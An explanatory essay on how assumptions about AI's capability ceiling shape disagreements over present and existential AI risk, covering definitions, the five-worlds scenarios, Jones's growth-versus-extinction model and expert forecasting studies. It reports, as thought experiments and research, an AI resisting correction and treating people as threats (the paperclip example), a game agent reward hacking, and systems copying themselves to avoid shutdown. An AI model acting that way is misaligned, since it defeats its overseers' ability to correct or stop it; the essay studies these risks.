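# How assumptions about the limits of AI capability shape views of its risks, and whether present and future concerns can be reconciled

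## What are the two kinds of concern, and what is a capability ceiling?

Worries about artificial intelligence (AI) come in two broad kinds. One is about present-day harms, the damage that AI systems already do through discrimination, fraud, surveillance or job loss. The other is about what much more capable systems might do in future, up to killing everyone. Many people hold both worries, but researchers and campaigners have tended to focus on one or the other, and since the mid-2010s they have argued, sometimes bitterly, over which deserves the attention of governments and funders.

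The argument depends on an assumption, often unstated, about how capable AI will become. A *capability ceiling* is the highest level of ability a person assumes AI will reach within the period they are judging. Two people can agree on everything AI does today and still disagree about its dangers because they assume different ceilings.

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example of present-day harm from American criminal justice. Investigative journalists reported that software used to evaluate offenders has led to harsher prison sentences for African-Americans than for Americans of European descent. In an earlier essay, Baum (2016) also mentioned excessive violence by military robots and injuries from self-driving cars.

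The best-known example of a future catastrophe is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which appears in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025). Someone gives an extremely capable AI system the goal of making paper clips, and it diverts resources from every other activity to make more of them. People would want to stop the system, which would defeat its goal, so it comes to treat them as a threat. It is also much cleverer than they are. Bostrom's point is that a harmless goal can become deadly when the system pursuing it can resist correction.

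### The terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Lawmakers need a more precise definition. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the state's 2025 law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, including those used for later modifications.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as a person, but there is no agreed definition. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues think the idea is flawed even in its most coherent form, partly because they doubt that people are truly general. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in Asterisk, defines a stricter notion, *strong AGI*, as AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least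 as well as top humans in virtually everything. The essay was written jointly by forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade and sceptics who expect something more like the arrival of electricity.

*Superintelligence* is a further level of capability, at which AI far exceeds people, including large groups of experts, across virtually all tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), similarly defines it as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. The report adds that superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that even AI far beyond the human level might be unable to cure ageing or restore the climate.

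*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend. Developers already struggle with it in small systems. Brookings describes a program trained to play a racing game with points as its reward. It went round in circles collecting points instead of trying to win the race. The paper-clip story illustrates the same problem with far more at stake.

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of sudden or lasting harm on the scale of a society or more. *Existential risk* is narrower, covering only the chance of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed a tenth of the world's people would be catastrophic, but not existential if the survivors could rebuild. The legal threshold for "catastrophic" can be much lower. Under California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a risk counts as catastrophic if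 a frontier model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. A bad industrial accident would meet that threshold, so a politician who speaks of "catastrophic AI risk" may not mean anything close to extinction.

### Three claims about a ceiling

People who doubt that AI will become dangerously capable may be claiming that it *cannot* pass some level of capability, that it will *not do so soon*, or that it will do so *without much effect on the world*. These claims are easy to confuse, and they need different evidence.

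Claims that AI can never reach some level of ability tend to apply to a particular way of building it. In 2023 Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun argued, as Brookings recounts, that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, however long it was trained. They wanted AI to learn from the world that language describes, so the limit they proposed may not apply to systems that learn in other ways. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that language models cannot have general intelligence because it requires sentience, and they have no mechanism for feeling anything. She may be right, but a system that feels nothing could still outperform people at planning or hacking, and most arguments about catastrophe depend only on performance.

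A forecast of "not soon" can go out of date. In July 2025 Brookings saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. A year later Genewein and colleagues described the automation of AI research by AI as having "only just begun". That cautious phrase does not establish that superintelligence is near, but it suggests that such forecasts need rechecking soon after they are made.

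A claim that a capability is far off can also be mistaken for a claim that it is impossible. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued that superintelligent AI was no threat to humanity because few experts in a survey expected it soon. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom, Etzioni's main target, had never assumed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), who recount the exchange in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, think the real disagreement was over whether work on the problem today is important and tractable. On that view, Etzioni and Bostrom could have agreed on the timing and still disagreed about the value of working on the problem now.

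The claim about effects, by contrast, is compatible with any level of machine capability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the sceptics in the joint essay, make it in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would change nothing for businesses or policymakers, however the company defined it. Industries would still need many complementary innovations before they could use the system productively, and those innovations spread at the speed of human institutions. They also object that people who fear AGI often confuse capability with power.

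In the Asterisk essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if anyone developed and deployed *strong* AGI within the next decade, things would not be normal. They don't expect this, because they think building such a system would require feedback from the real world, which would slow development. So, at least for the strongest systems, their confidence about AI's effects rests partly on a claim about when those systems will arrive. A reader can test their view by watching both how fast organisations adopt AI and whether AI learns to do without this slow feedback.

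An impressive new result can refute an impossibility claim outright and may move a forecast earlier, but it has very little bearing on the claim about effects. The joint essay can therefore predict that AI will master most existing tests within a few years while reporting that its contributors still "disagree on the upper bound of capabilities".

### Near in one way, far in another

The usual labels for the two kinds of concern are "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone looked at how writers on AI ethics and policy had defined these words and found four different things mixed together:

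- **Capabilities:** whether the issue comes from current AI systems or from much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether the consequences are immediate or stretch far into the future.
- **Certainty:** whether people understand the issue fairly well or are speculating.
- **Extremity:** whether to consider effects at every scale or to give priority to those that may be very large.

A single author could switch between these dimensions without noticing. Miles Brundage's 2017 career guide to AI policy defined near-term issues by timing, as those society is grappling with today, but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only, or mostly, when AI is much more advanced. All four dimensions are matters of degree, and they need not vary together.

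The first two are about time, while Prunkl and Whittlestone treat certainty and extremity more as motives. The AI researcher Andrew Ng appealed to certainty when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, arguing that nobody can work productively on a problem so remote. The funder Open Philanthropy appealed to extremity when it said that, other things being equal, it was more interested in developments that would affect more people and more deeply. People often know least about the largest possible harms, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension drives much of the divide. Their evidence is a handful of quoted definitions, not a survey of researchers, so it can show that the labels mislead but not how often.

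Surveillance illustrates the four dimensions. Suppose a government puts face-recognition cameras in its streets and uses them to enforce a dress code on women. The technology exists, so the issue is near-term in terms of capabilities. Some of the impacts, the fines and arrests, are immediate and quite certain. But Prunkl and Whittlestone also ask how AI that needs large amounts of data may affect privacy norms in the longer run. People who have grown up under the cameras might never ask for their removal, and a state that can identify every protester might become very hard to replace. These impacts are speculative, but they would last for generations, and they would be extreme if they occurred in many countries. Calling the issue "near-term" because the cameras already exist would leave out most of what is worrying about it.

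The same goes for inequality. The Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* warns that algorithmic bias, growing technological unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies could together lock in far more extreme global inequality than exists now. Prunkl and Whittlestone focus most of their own research on the lasting effects of fairly ordinary AI because they think both communities have neglected this area.

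### Presentists and futurists

Baum traces the split between the two communities to the 1960s, when pioneers such as Marvin Minsky and the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that machines would soon think as well as people. Good warned in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. The predictions failed, and the field entered a lean period known as the AI winter. Most researchers turned to narrow systems for particular jobs, and many came to see talk of human-level machines as an embarrassment. One of them, Nils Nilsson, later recalled a fear that the field would "risk losing our respectability".

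That settlement broke down in the 2010s. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, produced commercial successes and made dramatic predictions seem less far-fetched. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and celebrities took up its warnings. In the backlash that followed, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016 that the alarm distracted from discrimination that engineers were already building into their systems.

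Baum calls the two sides *presentists*, who want to focus on existing and near-term AI, and *futurists*, who want to focus on AI that could transform the world. Some futurists simply want to build such AI. Others argue on ethical grounds that if all lives count equally, and far more people may live in the future than are alive now, then anything that could cut that future short matters enormously. Baum finds it ironic that the same principle of equality leads some people to fight racial bias in sentencing and others to set that problem aside in favour of the distant future. Many presentists are engineers who distrust speculation and want to work on systems they can test.

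Baum wanted the two sides to unite around AI's effects on society. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, likewise called it a mistake to see the issues as two disconnected sets, but the dispute continued despite both appeals.

It became much more public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter, eventually signed by more than 31,000 people, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked whether humanity should let machines flood its information channels with propaganda, and whether it should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The research it cited in support included a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known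 informally as "Stochastic Parrots".

Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors on that paper replied on the website of DAIR, a research institute (2023). They accused the letter's backers of "fearmongering and AI hype" and of ignoring harms that companies were already causing: the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell as saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

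DAIR's charge that the letter addressed *none* of the ongoing harms seems too strong. The Future of Life Institute had called for watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm caused by AI, and DAIR itself endorsed the watermarks. But DAIR was right that the letter did not address the treatment of workers.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center added that the harms people were already feeling also needed attention.

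Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, warn against taking the two camps at face value. They consider "short term" and "long term" poor names, because bias will still exist decades from now and loss of control over AI may do damage within a decade. They do find a real difference, which is that one side thinks people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems they cannot control, while the other thinks the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. This is close to a disagreement about the ceiling, although they also find differences of values and professional culture that no forecast would settle. Some people who work on present harms don't rely on a low ceiling. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, say that they take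 long-term risks seriously but object to setting priorities around a hypothetical AGI.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

In 2019 the AI in everyday use was mostly narrow, and nobody knew how to build the superhuman machines that some people worried about. Superintelligence still does not exist, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether progress will level off near the human level. But they list things that AI runs have already done at great expense, including producing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch and finding, validating and drafting patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that much of the internet runs on. AI was already causing harm in 2019, but the harms now extend to general-purpose chatbots. Loi and colleagues report that safeguards against election misinformation failed to recognise and protect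 regional candidates in Germany and Switzerland. Such systems are also getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that AI work that needs a billion dollars of computing today would need about a quarter of a million dollars' worth in six years, which would put it within reach of many more people, including some attackers.

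## How does the assumed ceiling change the verdict on AI?

Judging AI as a whole means weighing its benefits against its harms, and both depend on how capable it becomes. Three ceilings cover most of the possibilities: AI could stay near today's level, match human experts in most intellectual work, or far surpass them.

If AI stayed near today's level, it would remain useful and harmful in mostly familiar ways, but its effects could still grow a good deal because people have barely begun to use what exists. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) cite a survey in which a majority of American doctors said they used AI. That figure includes software that types up dictated notes, and only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor think the social effects of current capabilities over the next three to five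 years are "anyone's guess", and they note that the delusions some chatbot users develop surprised most observers. A low ceiling would make human extinction hard to imagine and give institutions time to learn about a technology that had stopped changing, but AI could still cause harm, including harm that is hard to predict.

If AI's ceiling is the level of human experts, the gains would be much larger, because expertise is scarce and expensive. Software as good as a capable doctor or biologist could serve people who have never been able to see one. It could also put many experts out of work, and it might help someone making a weapon as readily as someone making a vaccine. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak describe another danger in *Five Worlds of AI* (2023). Oppressive governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people can refuse. Machines that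 did the same work would remove that check. At this ceiling, catastrophic risk is real, but it comes mainly from how people use AI.

If AI can far exceed human ability, its best and worst outcomes both become extreme. In a November 2026 post, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and could outperform the best humans in nearly every field, and he warned that people might lose control of it (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*). In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) argues that AI that could transform living standards is also the AI most likely to threaten human existence.

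A higher ceiling widens the range of possible outcomes, and whether it improves or worsens the verdict on AI depends on how likely the bad end is.

Some people reject the idea that AI capability can be ranked in levels. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whose objections Alexander answers in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, denies that intelligence is a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to machines. He has a point, since existing AI systems are much better at some tasks than others. But the three levels are only shorthand for which valuable and dangerous tasks AI will be able to do, and people have to make some assumption about that.

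### Five worlds

Aaronson and Barak outlined an early set of possible outcomes for AI in April 2023. They borrowed the format from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds we might live in, depending on the answers to some open problems in mathematics. Aaronson and Barak's worlds depend on law and politics as well as technology, and they allow that humanity could move from one to another.

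| World | How capable AI becomes | What happens | What regulation could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Progress soon runs out of steam, or AI costs too much for most jobs | Some gains in productivity, with limited effects for good or bad | Little of importance |
| Futurama | AI does many experts' tasks cheaply, in places better than any human, but remains a tool | A change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and a large benefit overall | Keep power dispersed, test systems somewhat as regulators test drugs, and strengthen defences against misuse |
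| AI-Dystopia | The same as in Futurama | Mass surveillance, heavy job losses, a tiny rich elite and deeper inequality | The rules for Futurama aim to prevent this world |
| Singularia | AI improves itself and comes to resemble an alien civilisation | The machines are benevolent and provide unlimited abundance | Nothing, except perhaps hurry AI along |
| Paperclipalypse | The same as in Singularia | The machines are hostile or indifferent, and humanity dies out | Nothing short of a worldwide ban backed by military force |

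The assumed ceiling on AI capability narrows the choice of worlds but doesn't settle it. Futurama and AI-Dystopia share their technical assumptions, and so do Singularia and Paperclipalypse. A reader named Matt commented on the post that one camp in AI safety worries about Futurama versus AI-Dystopia and the other about Singularia versus Paperclipalypse, so it was no wonder they agreed on nothing. He added that neither camp seemed to expect AI to fizzle.

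Aaronson and Barak declined to give probabilities, but the forecasting site Metaculus has since collected some in *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024). Its 245 forecasters put Futurama at 29.9%, AI-Dystopia at 26.3% and Singularia at 18.3%, judged as of 2050. More than half of the probability falls on Futurama and AI-Dystopia, the two worlds with the middle ceiling, and is split almost evenly between the good result and the bad one. These forecasts deserve little weight. Forecasters have little incentive to predict Paperclipalypse, since nobody would be left to reward them for being right. The line between Futurama and AI-Dystopia is also partly subjective, and Aaronson and Barak acknowledge that two people could look at the same future and disagree about which of the two it was.

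A commenter on LessWrong, under *Five worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak*, made the more serious complaint that the map groups futures by how they end and then uses one vivid example to represent each group. This matters most for Aaronson and Barak's argument about regulation. They argue that rules would be superfluous if humanity knew it was heading for Singularia, the good ending, and that ordinary rules could delay the end by perhaps a few years if it were heading for Paperclipalypse, the bad one. They conclude that there may be a methodological reason to concentrate on the other worlds, however likely doom is. But nobody will know in advance which of the two endings is coming. Under the highest assumed ceiling on AI capability, the useful rules would be ones that made the good ending more likely, and the map leaves out such rules because it treats the ending as given.

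### Four positions on the map

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), think AI is overhyped and already doing harm. "Stochastic Parrots," a paper Bender co-wrote, argues that language models string words together according to patterns in their training data without understanding what the words mean. She and others also accused the backers of the 2023 open letter of "fearmongering and AI hype." On this view, predictions of utopia and doom both make AI companies' products look more powerful than they are.

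This position does not fit Aaronson and Barak's scenarios very well. It combines the technology of AI-Fizzle with many of the social effects of AI-Dystopia, whereas they assume that if AI fizzles, its harms will be limited too. That assumption seems doubtful, because an employer can replace staff with software that does the job badly, and a court can rely on an inaccurate risk score. Where harm comes from people trusting a weak system too much, a lower ceiling on AI capability may make the harm worse.

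Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, belong somewhere between Futurama and AI-Dystopia. They argue that AI's effects will be slow, though people often take them to be predicting that its capabilities will stall. Interest in their work rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, and they told these new sympathisers that they might have misunderstood it. They write of AI today that "benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", and they expect this to remain true "even in the face of hypothetical developments such as self-improvement in AI capabilities", because many of the limits on what AI can do in the world lie outside the technology itself.

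Their position still assumes a ceiling. They call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined", so they rule out the top level of the ladder or at least deny that it means anything. They also concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If they are wrong, they think they will probably be entirely wrong. Someone who accepts their reasoning therefore still has to decide how much to worry about the possibility that it fails.

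Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider existing AI useful and have no major objection to it. Their verdict on superintelligence is the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a comment under Aaronson and Barak's post, Yudkowsky disputed the idea that doom requires a machine obsessed with one strange goal. He argued that training might give a system thousands of small desires. Most would be easy to satisfy, but some would "imply using up all the nearby galaxies", and no combination of them would include people living happily. Because Yudkowsky and Soares think AI at the highest ceiling would almost certainly lead to Paperclipalypse, they can praise today's systems and still want the research to stop.

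The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks highly capable AI would bring mostly benefits. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he described present AI as "a computer program like any other", which people own and control. Looking ahead, he called AI "quite possibly the most important – and best – thing our civilization has ever created" and expected every child to have an infinitely patient tutor and every scientist a tireless collaborator. He considers the fear that AI will decide to kill everyone a category error, because in his view a machine isn't alive and so doesn't want anything.

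By 2026 Andreessen had raised his estimate of what AI can do, but not his estimate of its danger. He told Joe Rogan that the newest models were "as smart as a person" and that AGI had already arrived, according to TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago’*. His firm's summary of the same interview, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026), says he expects the long-term effects to be overwhelmingly positive. His optimism evidently depends on the claim that software has no goals, rather than on a low ceiling for AI. That claim is weak, because safety depends on whether a system acts as if it had a goal. The racing-game program that chased points instead of the finish line did so without being alive. The critic Alan Jacobs, in notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, also points out that Andreessen calls AI infinitely compassionate when he describes its benefits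 and mere code when he discusses its dangers.

Andreessen makes a better point when he asks people who fear AI what testable hypothesis they are putting forward and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. These are fair questions even though he has money at stake, and his answers matter more now that he advises the American president, as CSIS notes in *Beyond P(doom)* (2026).

Andreessen, like Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and thinks that institutions do more than technology to hold it back. According to his firm's summary in another *Beyond P(doom)* page (2026), he sees regulation and policy choices as barriers to progress. Narayanan and Kapoor think some of those institutions badly need reform, but they also think the slow stages of adoption give society chances to steer AI.

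### The same values, opposite verdicts

An example with invented numbers shows how much the verdict on AI depends on the assumed ceiling. Suppose that continuing to develop AI is worth +5 to the world if AI stops near today's level and +30 if it stops at the level of human experts. If AI goes far beyond that, development has an 80% chance of going well, worth +200, and a 20% chance of going badly, worth −2,000. The expected value in this last case is 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 2,000, or −240.

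Ruth and Omar accept all of these figures. They differ only in how likely they think each ceiling is.

| | Near today (+5) | Expert level (+30) | Far above (−240) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's beliefs | 70% | 29% | 1% | +9.8 |
| Omar's beliefs | 20% | 40% | 40% | −83 |

Ruth concludes that development should continue, and Omar concludes that it should stop. If they argued in public, Ruth might accuse Omar of ignoring the sick people AI could help, and Omar might accuse Ruth of being careless with everyone's life. Both accusations would be wrong, because they value the outcomes identically.

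Ruth's verdict is also fragile. If she raised her probability for the top level from 1% to about 5% and lowered the others in proportion, her expected value would fall to zero, even though she would still think superintelligence unlikely. With stakes this high, people who are confident in a low ceiling would have to show that superintelligence is *very* improbable, but they sometimes argue as though it were enough to show that it is improbable.

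Many people distrust this kind of calculation, with some reason. The result depends heavily on the figure of −2,000, and anyone can get the answer they want by making the disaster large enough. An expected value also doesn't determine what a government should do when some of its advisers share Ruth's beliefs and others share Omar's, which is a problem for the later discussion of policy.

### What the ceiling leaves open

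Suppose Ruth and Omar learn that the chance of superintelligence going badly is 5% rather than 20%. The top level becomes worth +90. Ruth's total rises slightly, to +13.1, and Omar's jumps to +49. He still believes in a much higher ceiling than she does, but that now makes him more enthusiastic about AI than she is. The switch comes at about 9%, where 200 × (1 − *p*) equals 2,000 × *p*. Below that, the top level has positive value. Andreessen and Yudkowsky both expect very powerful machines but are on opposite sides of this threshold.

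Not all estimates from well-informed people fall on the safe side. Common Dreams reports that Geoffrey Hinton has put the overall chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%. If only superintelligence could do this, and superintelligence were 40% likely, as Omar thinks, Hinton's figure would imply a 25–50% chance of extinction once superintelligence existed.

Much therefore depends on whether people could control such systems, and even those who grant the high ceiling for the sake of argument disagree about this. Barak replied to Yudkowsky in the comments under their post that most people would recoil from any goal that used up all the Earth's resources, and that humanity has learned to care more about preserving other species. He added that even a very intelligent machine would be unsure about the distant future, so it would have a reason to keep humans in case they turned out to be useful.

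Barak's argument offers some comfort about extinction but much less about other outcomes, since a machine could preserve humanity as people preserve rare animals, in small numbers and on its own terms. Yudkowsky's argument also has a gap. He says that goals compatible with human happiness are rare among those that could arise by accident in training. But developers do not pick goals at random, and the dispute is over whether their methods push a system towards good ones reliably enough. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without having solved alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

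A ceiling always refers to some period, so a person could consistently hold Ruth's beliefs about the next five years and Omar's about the next forty. Whether they favour development today would depend on whether it brings the later systems closer and whether anyone can prepare for those systems now. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that preparing so far ahead is possible. They say that at the start of the industrial revolution it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

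A delay can also change the odds of disaster. If ten years of safety research would cut them from 20% to 5%, Omar's figure would rise from −83 to +49, and he should be willing to wait unless the losses from the delay exceeded the difference. If waiting would not make AI any safer, he would have no reason to prefer a delay to a permanent halt.

### Jones's model: how much danger are the gains worth?

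The figures +200 and −2,000 in the example are arbitrary. Jones tried to work out the same trade-off from the value people place on their own lives. The numbers below come from his 2023 working paper, and a later version appeared in a journal in 2024.

He starts by assuming a high ceiling. AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, compared with the 2% that Americans have averaged for 150 years, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to run it. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that, if people survive, they keep their new level of consumption for ever. If *g* is the growth rate and *δ* the yearly risk, consumption rises from *c*₀ to *c*₀*e*^(*gT*), and the chance of survival is *e*^(−*δT*).

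One more year of AI brings extra consumption and a small chance of losing everything. The two balance when

*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American Jones puts this at about 6, because economists commonly value a year of life at around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 10. Society should therefore run the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption to them.

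How rich that is depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Economists measure this with *γ* (gamma), the curvature of *utility*, which is the benefit people get from what they consume. When a person's consumption doubles, the benefit of one more dollar falls to half of what it was if *γ* is 1, a quarter if it is 2 and an eighth if it is 3.

| *γ* | Best rise in consumption | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction |
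|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% |

With *γ* at 1, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for being 55 times richer, but with *γ* at 2, it should stop running the AI after four and a half years. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should not run the AI at all, whatever the value of *γ*. Jones says he made up both risk figures. Since nobody can tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk here, the model cannot settle whether to continue, but it does show that such a small difference can change the answer.

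In Jones's model, growth and danger affect the best stopping point only through their ratio. If more capable AI doubled both, society should aim for the same level of consumption and accept the same total risk, but it would get there in half the time. A higher ceiling therefore changes the verdict only if it changes that ratio, an implication Jones does not draw out.

Poorer people should be more willing to gamble on AI, because extra money would benefit them more. Jones makes this point in general terms, and his formula can illustrate it. With *γ* at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption. That is well below 5, so this person should want the AI even at the 2% risk that the average American should refuse. Two people who agree about the ceiling and the danger could still disagree about AI because one is richer.

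In a second version of the model, all the danger comes on the day society adopts the AI, and Jones works out the largest risk of extinction worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, which economists call a *singularity*. In some cases AI also halves the death rate, which raises the average lifespan to 200 years.

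| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite wealth is worth surprisingly little when *γ* is 2 or more, because utility then has an upper limit. With *γ* at 2, the average American already has 6 of a possible 7 units of utility, so even infinite consumption could add only one. Once Jones discounts the future, ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway. The largest risk worth taking is therefore half of one-seventh, or about 7%. With *γ* at 1 or below, utility has no upper limit, and any risk short of certain death would be acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that a large literature in economics favours values above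 1.

Longer lives change the answer far more than wealth does, because added years of life directly offset the years that extinction would take away, and their value isn't restricted by the limit on what money can buy. Someone who hopes that AI will cure cancer and heart disease may therefore have a better argument for accepting risk than someone who hopes it will make everybody rich. But the table is based on the assumptions that life expectancy doubles, which is a lot to expect, and that people cannot get the same cures from safer and less capable systems.

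Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones does so and leaves lifespans alone, the acceptable risk for a singularity falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with *γ* at 2, because extinction would destroy more that matters. When AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. That figure is not a good reason to take such a gamble, because it depends on the assumptions Jones makes. He holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths mean a population that grows faster for ever, and he chooses a discount rate at which the future with AI counts about eleven times as much as the future without it. He also offers a simpler case in which the same number of people are born every year, so the population does not grow for ever. Doubling lifespans then doubles the number of people alive, and someone who wanted only to maximise total welfare would accept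 a risk of up to 50%, which still seems very high.

This is partly because Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Any one person's odds of dying are the same in both cases. Many people feel that extinction is much worse because nobody would be left to recover, and Jones acknowledges that this view would lower the acceptable risks.

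He also leaves out safety research. If that research can reduce the danger, it may be best to delay using the AI until further work stops helping, and only then decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a summary and extension of the model for non-economists, explored such pauses, and a correction in August 2025 reported that under some assumptions pausing is better than not pausing. Jones has since addressed how much to spend on reducing the risk, in a 2025 paper listed in his slides on *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025).

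## How much of the disagreement among experts comes down to the ceiling?

Ruth and Omar disagreed only about how capable AI would become. Real experts can also disagree about how fast AI will improve, whether people can control it and how much the worst outcomes should count. Several groups of researchers have tried to find out which of these disagreements accounts for most of the difference in experts' views of AI's risks.

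In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament on risks to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median *superforecaster*, a generalist with an outstanding record of prediction, gave 0.38%. The two groups worked together for months and earned rewards for persuasive arguments, but neither persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worrying, so in 2023 the institute made the most thorough attempt yet to explain the disagreement, with fewer people and more time.

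### Eight weeks of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe this second attempt as an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. They recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The concerned group were mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

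The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was strictly defined as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than a trillion dollars a year.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks. Each had to summarise the other side's views, and they mostly did it well. The sceptics' estimate then rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their figures, but three of them credited the response of governments and the public to AI that spring rather than anything their opponents had said.

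The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their conclusions. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, mostly about events that might happen by 2030, and made forecasts on the best 33. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

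This sounds like almost nothing partly because the measure averages over both possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. By the institute's measure, learning whether the event happens provides only about 5–10% of the information the participant would get from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will occur, though most people would call the event important.

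The sceptics had even less room to revise their estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%, because that possibility alone would imply a present estimate above 0.1%.

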